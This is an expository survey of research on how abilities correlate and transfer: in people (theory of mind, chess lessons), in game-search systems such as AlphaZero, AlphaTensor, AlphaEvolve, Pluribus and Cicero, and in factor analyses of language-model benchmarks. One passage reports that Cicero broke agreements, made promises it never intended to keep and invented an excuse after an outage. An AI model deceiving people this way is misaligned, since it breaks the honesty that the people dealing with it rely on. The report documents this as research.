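Psychologists often measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Test-takers look at photographs of eyes and pick which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In *Eyes and IQ*, Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) combined 77 results from 3,583 participants and found that scores correlated with intelligence at 0.24, the same as for chess. Verbal and non-verbal intelligence mattered about equally. Baker and colleagues had expected a stronger link for tests that use stories, because these require more explicit reasoning. The earlier studies of typical adults that they cite found correlations of 0.18 to 0.40 for such tests.

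A single test may understate the connection because it measures the underlying ability poorly. In *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind* (2018), Coyle, Elpers and colleagues gave college students both the Eyes test and a short-story test, and estimated g from a college admissions exam. The estimate of g correlated at about 0.34 with each test but at 0.65 with a factor representing what the two tests had in common. The two tests correlated with each other at only 0.27. If they reflect the common factor equally, each has a loading of √0.27, or about 0.52, so the expected correlation between g and each test is 0.65 × 0.52, or about 0.34.

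Research on emotional intelligence finds a similar pattern when it uses tasks with better and worse answers instead of self-ratings. *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Carolyn MacCann and colleagues, 2014) tested 688 college students on perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, as well as on conventional abilities. In one of the two models that fitted the data adequately, emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g, much like an ordinary mental ability. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) found further support for this kind of structure in 830 people who took different tests.

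The broadest comparison gives less support for a close link. In 2021 Bryan and Mayer published *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, which covers 87 studies and 24,627 participants. They sorted tests into those about people, such as recognising emotions, and those about things, such as mathematics and spatial puzzles. The table gives their correlations, with the chess figure for comparison. The last column uses the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes bell-curve distributions.

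| Abilities compared | Correlation (r) | Variance shared (r²) | Chance that the better of two people at one is also better at the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and fluid reasoning | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Reasoning about people and reasoning about things | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Two tests of reasoning about people | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Two tests of reasoning about things | 0.74 | 55% | 77% |

Bryan and Mayer corrected their three figures for random error in the tests, so noisy measurement does not easily explain the 0.29. A mathematician's score strongly predicts how well she will do on spatial puzzles but only weakly predicts how well she will read a face.

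But tests of social skills also correlate weakly with each other. Social intelligence correlated with emotional intelligence at only 0.23, no more strongly than with reasoning about things. Either dealing with people takes several fairly separate skills, or some of the tests don't measure what they are supposed to. This makes it hard to know whether to rely on the low correlations for single tests or the much higher ones for common factors. Most of the tests also measure only whether a person can recognise or explain what someone feels or thinks. A negotiator has to act on that knowledge, against someone who may be hiding their thoughts and feelings, and a multiple-choice test of photographs can't measure that skill.

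### Training one skill and testing another

For much of the nineteenth century, teachers defended Latin and geometry as training for the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in a 1901 paper, *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they had improved a good deal, then estimated the areas of other shapes and sizes. Some of the improvement carried over, but much less than one would expect if practice had strengthened judgement in general. Thorndike concluded that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

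Researchers distinguish near transfer, improvement on tasks similar to those trained, from far transfer, improvement on quite different tasks. A simple measure of transfer is the transfer ratio, the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained tasks. If a course raised children's chess scores by one standard deviation and their mathematics scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the ratio would be 0.1.

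In the largest test of chess lessons, *Chess in Schools* (2016), John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to give 30 hours of chess lessons to pupils aged 9 and 10 or to carry on as usual. About 4,000 pupils took part. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups had practically the same results in the national mathematics tests, and the lessons made no detectable difference to reading or science either. The trial could have missed a benefit that faded within the year, but such a brief benefit would be a weak argument for using chess to train the mind.

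Smaller studies had looked far more promising. In 2016 Sala and Gobet combined 24 of them, with 2,788 young people who took chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on academic and cognitive tests. However, very few of the studies had an active control group, which does some other new activity instead of chess. Without one, it is hard to tell the effect of chess from that of an enthusiastic visitor, a break from routine or the expectation of doing well.

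Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the larger one, 233 children learned chess, learned checkers or had ordinary lessons. After 25 hours of teaching, the three groups did not differ significantly at solving mathematical problems. The smaller experiment, with 52 children, replaced checkers with the board game Go. The groups again did not differ significantly, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

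Other kinds of training have a similar history. Sala and Gobet's *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) covers 54 studies and 6,984 children. Studies that neither assigned children at random nor gave the comparison group another activity found gains of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the overall effect was about zero after allowing for the quality of the designs. Their *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2020) covers training in holding and manipulating information in mind. This training improved performance on memory tasks, and the closer the task was to the exercises, the more it helped, which is consistent with Thorndike's findings. It had essentially no effect on intelligence or schoolwork, and the average effect was 0.001 standard deviations in studies that gave the comparison group another activity.

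Jacky Au and colleagues reported better results in *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2015). They combined 20 studies in which adults practised a demanding memory exercise, and found that fluid reasoning improved by about 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Critics replied that the gain was much smaller in studies with active controls.

*Your move* (2017), by Michael Rosholm and colleagues, reported mostly positive effects in Danish schools that replaced one mathematics lesson a week with a chess-based one. The benefits were larger for children who were bored or unhappy at school. But the study was not randomised, and the chess lessons also taught mathematics. It is therefore better evidence that chess can be an enjoyable way to teach mathematics than that skill at chess carries over to mathematics.

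The most convincing evidence for broad gains comes from ordinary education. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people. Many of the studies used natural experiments, such as laws that made children stay at school longer. Each extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points. This shows that training can raise scores across the board, but a school year contains many hundreds of hours of teaching across a wide range of subjects, which is quite different from training one narrow skill.

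### Why abilities can go together without transferring

It may seem odd that abilities correlate so reliably when training one does so little for the others. A toy model shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose that a child's abilities are:

chess = G + c and mathematics = G + m

Suppose a child's chess score is G + c and their mathematics score is G + m, where G is whatever the two abilities share, c is specific to chess and m is specific to mathematics. If G, c and m vary independently and by the same amount, the two scores correlate at 0.5. If chess lessons then add one point to every child's c, chess scores rise by a point, but mathematics scores and the correlation don't change. Lessons would help with mathematics only if they raised G.

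Most of what chess players learn seems to be specific to chess. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost almost all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned to recognise familiar arrangements of pieces, which does not help with learning fractions.

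Selection adds to the correlation. Bright children may be more likely to take up chess, win and keep playing, so adult players would be brighter than average even if chess made no one brighter.

Researchers still disagree about what g is. It may be a real common cause, such as the overall efficiency of a person's brain. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) discuss the alternative that g is a by-product of many mental processes that different tasks use in overlapping combinations, and they apply this idea to theory of mind. If the alternative is right, there is no single quantity for chess lessons to raise, and far transfer should be rare unless training improves the processes that many tasks use.

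A third account, mutualism, is harder to reconcile with the training results. It holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow, as when better reading makes it easier to learn science. If so, improving one ability should eventually improve others, though perhaps too slowly for a short trial to detect. Mutualism also predicts that loadings on g rise as children develop. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, tested this on 17,979 American children followed from kindergarten to fifth grade. The loadings on g stayed about the same, while most loadings on domain-specific factors increased. This fits better with the idea that children's skills become more specialised as they invest their general ability in particular subjects.

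### From people to AI systems

The causes of these correlations in people are mostly absent in AI. Twin studies suggest that many of the genes that affect one mental ability also affect others. Illness or poor nutrition in childhood can hold back several abilities at once, and a good school can improve several. Without these causes, the abilities of AI systems need not correlate as people's do. Where they do correlate, there must be another cause, such as the amount of data and computing power that developers use for training.

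Upbringing also gives people a minimum level of skill that the correlations do not show, because a correlation describes differences between people and leaves out what they have in common. Every grandmaster has spent years talking to others, guessing what they want and getting around the physical world. Even if chess skill had no correlation with social skill, a randomly chosen grandmaster would still be about as good with people as anyone else. By contrast, Stockfish, a program that only plays chess, has no social ability.

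The weakness of far transfer in people may not carry over to AI either. Thirty hours of chess is a tiny part of a child's experience and leaves most of what the child knows unchanged. Further training of a language model can change any of the network's internal numbers and can include more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Such training might improve a much wider range of skills than lessons do in people, or it might damage skills the model already had.

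## Game-search programs applied to engineering and negotiation

Stockfish can only play chess, but engineers have adapted the methods behind game-playing programs to arithmetic, chip design, poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### How a search program picks a move

The classic method is minimax. The program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, then scores the resulting positions. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it scores each move by the lowest-scoring position those replies can produce.

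| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Here the program plays B rather than A, which leads to the best position in the table only if the opponent blunders. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip scoring some positions. Once it has calculated that B guarantees a 5 and that one reply to C leads to a 2, it can drop C without scoring the other reply. Chess programs search this way many moves ahead. Deep Blue scored the positions at the end of the search using features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure, and so did Stockfish for many years.

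AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, works differently. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each move, and the value is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of positions through repeated simulations. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest total of:

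Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability under the policy, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations:

| Move | Average value (Q) | Policy (P) | Tries (n) | Bonus | Total |
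|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 79 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

The next simulation follows B, even though A has the better average. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages along the path. If the new value is 0.45, B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.07. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often, which is currently A.

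AlphaZero's network starts with random settings and learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the value output towards the result and the policy output towards the moves the search favoured. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from.

### What carried over between games

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), with almost identical settings. It overtook the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could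 be both general and strong. AlphaZero has since been superseded as a chess player, and Stockfish has adopted a neural network.

AlphaZero's trained skill did not carry over from one game to another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random settings, so the 44 million games of chess played in training contributed nothing to AlphaZero's Go. The chess network could not have processed a Go position, because it takes in an 8-by-8 board described by 119 layers of information, while the Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board described by 17.

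People also built some knowledge of the game into the "self-taught" program. They gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and set a maximum game length. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of computing them from the rules. But it still needed a game it could play millions of times and a score at the end, and turbine designers and negotiators have neither.

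### Matrix multiplication as a game

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 8 multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 but needs more additions. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

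In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a single-player game. The game starts with a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products of entries are needed to multiply matrices of a given size. Each move subtracts a simple tensor that corresponds to one multiplication. The player wins by reaching all zeros and loses a point for each move, so winning in fewer moves gives a faster algorithm. Any winning sequence of moves is a correct method for every pair of matrices of that size.

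Their program, AlphaTensor, played this game with a search based on AlphaZero's. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

The conversion took a lot of human work. The game typically has more than a trillion moves available at each turn, compared with hundreds in Go, so the team had to change how the search selected moves to consider. They designed a new network for tensors and made use of the many equivalent ways to write the same problem. They also generated practice examples by multiplying out random solutions, which is much easier than solving a tensor. With these additions, the program performed substantially better than plain AlphaZero.

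Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on all the matrix sizes up to 5 by 5, and report that sharing what it learned across sizes improved its overall performance. This is near transfer, since every task was the same game with a different starting position.

Other methods have since overtaken AlphaTensor. The table gives the number of multiplications each method uses for 4-by-4 matrices and the power of n at which the work grows if one applies the method repeatedly to large n-by-n matrices.

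| Method | Multiplications | Power of n | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 3 | Any |
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | 2.81 | Any |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | 2.78 | Modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | 2.79 | Real or complex numbers |

Mathematicians already knew methods with a much lower power, but these save work only for impractically large matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026. Within two months OpenAI had lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI in November, that no method can do better.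 The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, a statement that OpenAI has formalised in Lean. Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

AlphaTensor could score only explicit methods, written out move by move, whereas OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 upper bound showed that suitable methods must exist without constructing them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) then gave explicit methods. Pass describes his as "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is too large for practical use. A program confined to AlphaTensor's game could have kept finding better small methods without ever producing an existence proof like OpenAI's.

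The exponent also doesn't settle how many multiplications small matrices need. The November result implies that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices, that minimum is 12, which is too low to settle whether 48 is the best possible.

### Sorting routines and chip layouts

DeepMind used a similar approach for computer code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a routine to sort a short list as a single-player game. Each move by the program, AlphaDev, adds one low-level instruction, and the score rewards correct output and speed. The researchers supplied the instruction set and the tests. AlphaDev reduced the routine for three items from 18 instructions to 17, and the one for five items from 46 to 42. The new routines were added to a standard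 library for the C++ programming language, where they made sorting much faster for very short lists and slightly faster for long ones. Within days, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos prompted GPT-4, a general language model, to find the same saving for three items without game search.

Google's work on chip layout is harder to judge. The task is to position a chip's large blocks, such as memory units, before filling in the much smaller components around them. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers treated this as a game in which each move places one block on a grid. The final score combines estimates of wire length, wire crowding and density. A trained network chose the moves without looking ahead, so the method shares AlphaZero's trial-and-error learning but not its tree search. The researchers reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as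 or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

The dispute is mostly about whether other methods could have done the job. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it and accepts some that make it worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck. According to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), other Google researchers claimed in a 2022 study that properly implemented annealing outperformed the *Nature* method. The assessment comes from an outside team that built an open-source version of Google's method so that others could test it against alternatives.

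*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the *Nature* team's reply, objected that the outside team had not pretrained the network on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early, and that the test chips were unrepresentative of modern designs. The pretraining objection is directly relevant to transfer because the *Nature* paper had claimed that experience with some chips made the network better at laying out new ones. If so, a test without pretraining leaves out a large part of the method.

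Google has used the layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, which is good evidence that they work. However, this doesn't show that annealing with the same computing power would have done worse, and outsiders can't run that comparison on Google's private designs. The case is reasonable evidence that a game-like method can do useful engineering, but much weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives. Even a clearly better score might not mean a better chip, because wire length and crowding are only proxies for the finished chip's speed, power use and cost.

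### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses general language models in place of the specialised game-playing network. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes. The evaluator scores the results, and the system stores the promising ones in a database for the next round. This is an evolutionary method, but like game search, it explores many options and uses scores to decide where to look next.

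The same system worked on quite different problems. On over 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another rule it found, for splitting up large matrix multiplications, sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.

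In each case, people had already set up the problem so that solutions could be scored. For the data centres, Novikov and colleagues used a simulator built on records of past workloads, then tested the rule on recent workloads not used to develop it. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated gain, so the score was a good guide to the real goal. The chip design result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, a simplification that Google's standard design software also found later in the process.

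The amount of human preparation varies a great deal. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that the company set up most of the mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and finding hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Writing a score takes little time if someone else has already stated the problem precisely, but working out what to score may be most of the work if the goal is vague.

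Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Google still sees a wide market for the system. It became generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager.

AlphaEvolve does not fully fit the pattern from AlphaZero, where the method transferred between tasks but the trained skill did not. Its Gemini models applied the same coding skill to data centres, circuits and geometry. In tests on matrix multiplication, the system did worse without the evolutionary loop or with only a small language model, so both the search and the model's skill contributed. The models gained that skill from training on a very broad range of material, not from playing a game. AlphaTensor's network, by contrast, was trained from scratch and had no chess skill to transfer.

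### Bluffing without reading people

Poker looks like a better test of social skill than chess because the players hide their cards and bluff. Ordinary minimax also doesn't work for poker, because the value of a large bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with bad cards. If a player bets big only with strong hands, opponents will soon learn to fold.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, in 2019. It developed a general strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single server. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better other choices would have done, and became more likely to make the better ones in future. During a real game, it improved on this strategy by searching ahead from the current situation. The search allowed for opponents changing how they played the rest of the hand, for example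 by folding or raising more often.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, which puts the average about 1.9 standard errors above zero and is fairly good evidence of an edge. In a separate test, five copies of the program played against one professional at a time and also won overall.

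The poker program Pluribus learned to bluff by calculating which mixture of bets would be hard to exploit. It used no data from human games and did not adapt its strategy to its opponents' habits. Its success shows that a program can beat experts at a game full of deception with very little social modelling. This worked because poker has fixed rules, a small set of legal actions and an exact score in chips. Pluribus could not deal with someone who was free to refuse to play or suggest a different game.

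### Cicero and Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to real negotiation. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Before each turn they talk in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and their promises are not binding. Even a player who is hard to exploit can rarely win without allies.

In 2021, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained a program from scratch, by self-play alone, on a version of Diplomacy without messages. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. A group can play Diplomacy in several stable ways, much as drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a program that practices against copies of itself may not learn the one people use.

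Meta's next design, Cicero, therefore started from human behaviour. Its developers used records of about 40,000 online games, with nearly 13 million messages. On each turn, one model predicts what every player is likely to do, given the board and the conversation. A planning module then looks for better moves by maximising, in simplified form:

expected result − λ KL(π ‖ π_human)

Here π is a player's strategy and π_human is the predicted human one. The second term penalizes moving away from human play, like the penalty that stops a language model from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The planner ignores how people play when λ is zero and only imitates them when λ is very large. It chooses moves for Cicero and moves to seek from its partner. A language model then writes messages that fit this plan, and filters remove many that are nonsensical or would give away too much.

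In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the other players' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. The league did not include a version of Cicero that sent no messages, so these results don't measure how much its messages helped.

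Other evidence suggests that Cicero's success came mostly from its planning. In a 200-game tournament without messages, two versions of a related Meta program ranked first and third on Elo in a field that included 62 people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen matches of the full game between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. They analysed the messages separately from the moves and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people strategically but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, both of which the best human players rely on.

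This is consistent with *AI Deception* (2023), which gives examples of Cicero breaking agreements and making commitments that it never intended to keep, even though Meta had tried to train it to be honest. Cicero could deceive people often without being good at it. Because it recalculates its plan every turn, it can make a promise that fits the current plan and break it when another plan scores better. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A language model trained on human messages could produce that excuse by imitation, without calculating what the other player would believe.

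Cicero is still the most relevant of these programs to the supply-contract example, because it had to reach agreements in ordinary language. To rebuild it to negotiate supply contracts, engineers would need a list of the possible deals, a way to estimate what each is worth to both sides, and records of thousands of similar negotiations. Diplomacy's rulebook and an online gaming site provided all of this for Cicero, but a company's records of past contracts would lack much of it.

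## Correlations between benchmark scores across language models

It makes little sense to ask whether Cicero or AlphaTensor is better overall, because neither can do the other's task. But language models can all take the same tests, so researchers can check whether models that do well at one thing also do well at others, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. On existing benchmarks they do, and more consistently than people. It is harder to say why, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

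### The one-factor model

Spearman's equation for people's scores works for models too, though it helps to split the part it leaves over in two:

score = loading × general ability + specific part + noise

The specific part is lasting skill that helps on this benchmark but not on the others, such as knowing an obscure programming language. Noise is luck, which would change if the model took the test again. If scores and general ability are in standard units, a loading of 0.8 means general ability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in scores, and the specific part and noise account for the remaining 36%.

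Researchers estimate the loadings with factor analysis, which analyzes only the variation that benchmarks share. Many instead use a simpler method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models (the first component), then the sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, prefers factor analysis for judging what benchmarks measure, because components mix shared and unshared variation. The percentages of variation explained by the two methods are not interchangeable.

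If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If twelve benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.73, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance in scores. If they are unrelated, it accounts for 8%, but only when the sample of models is very large. In small samples, chance correlations raise this share. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis, which compares the real components with those from random or shuffled scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shuffled the scores of seven models on five benchmarks many times, and the first component's share was about 58% or more in one out of 20 shuffles.

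### How closely scores agree

Ilić and Gignac (2024) published the largest early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many entries were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac dropped those with similar names and sizes, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. For people, Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share of the variance at 40% to 50%.

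The comparison with people is a little unfair because the models vary so much in size. A sample that includes all of them is like a group of toddlers and adults, in which almost any two mental tests would correlate strongly. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. This distinction is close to Chollet's between skill and the ability to acquire it.

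*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The factors were comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means how well a model predicts ordinary text. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51, but language modelling correlated with it at only 0.22. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text.

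Three factors are a lot to estimate from 29 models, nine of which were versions of GPT-3 or its successor InstructGPT. The three-factor solution also fitted the data rather badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where social scientists usually want at least 0.9. Several larger datasets favour a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

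Epoch AI tested more directly whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others. It sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared how they ranked models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test. The individual correlations are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

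### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which addresses a practical problem. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. The index connects them through models that took both easier and harder ones. It assumes that the expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

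expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5 should score 50% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 12%.

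There are also separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field. The most specialised programs get no score at all. Stockfish cannot answer science questions, so it is missing from these datasets, as are nearly all the systems that would weaken the correlations most.

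Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the index's data in late 2025 to see what a single number leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second explained much less and was borderline statistically significant under parallel analysis. The table shows some of the largest weights. A dash means the benchmark was not among those with the most weight on that component.

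| Benchmark | What it tests | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 | – |
| CadEval | Computer-aided design | 0.24 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 0.23 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | – | 0.42 |
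| Factorio Learning Environment | Building automated factories in a video game | – | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | – | −0.35 |

The second component separates agentic skill, the ability to carry out a task over many steps using tools, from mathematics and vision. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". A model with a high score can still be good at mathematics, but it is worse at it than its overall level would suggest. The same pattern appears in later models, as in the split between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics and software.

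CadEval and Factorio, the two tests closest to engineering, fall on different components. CadEval has about the same weight on the first component as software and mathematics tests, so models that do well in general tend to do well on it. Factorio stands out on the second component, probably because a player has to keep a factory running through a long series of actions. Designing a part and running a project may therefore be partly separate skills in language models, though two tests are weak evidence.

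Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This standard technique may make models' scores look more consistent across benchmarks than they are, because a model with an unusual weakness on a benchmark it was never tested on would get an ordinary score there.

### Release dates and model size

Two skills can correlate strongly across models just because developers have been improving both. Suppose that a model's score on each of two skills is a term that depends on its release date, with a variance of 4 across the sample, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The scores have only the date term in common, so their correlation is:

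4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Among models released on the same day, the date term is constant and the correlation is zero, so knowing which of two models is better at the first skill doesn't help predict which is better at the second.

With twelve skills of this kind, the first component would explain 82% of the variance. Zhu found a similar share, 79%, in real scores on 12 benchmarks from July 2026. A large first component is therefore weak evidence that abilities are correlated among models of the same age. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's results include models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test.

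Researchers can remove the date effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts and analysing the remainder. In the invented example, the remainders would have nothing in common. Krakauer collected real scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries were missing, so most of the analysis used 19 models with scores on the same five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Removing its effect cut the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and the remainders still correlated at 0.71 on average.

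Zhu got a similar result from 96 more recent entries, some of which were the same model run at different effort settings. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. However, both adjustments remove some real progress along with the confound, because later models are better partly for reasons that improve many skills at once. They also don't remove differences between large and small models released at the same time.

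Model size can inflate correlations in the same way as date. Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), examined 19 difficult tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after allowing for each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns regards that factor as largely a stand-in for size.

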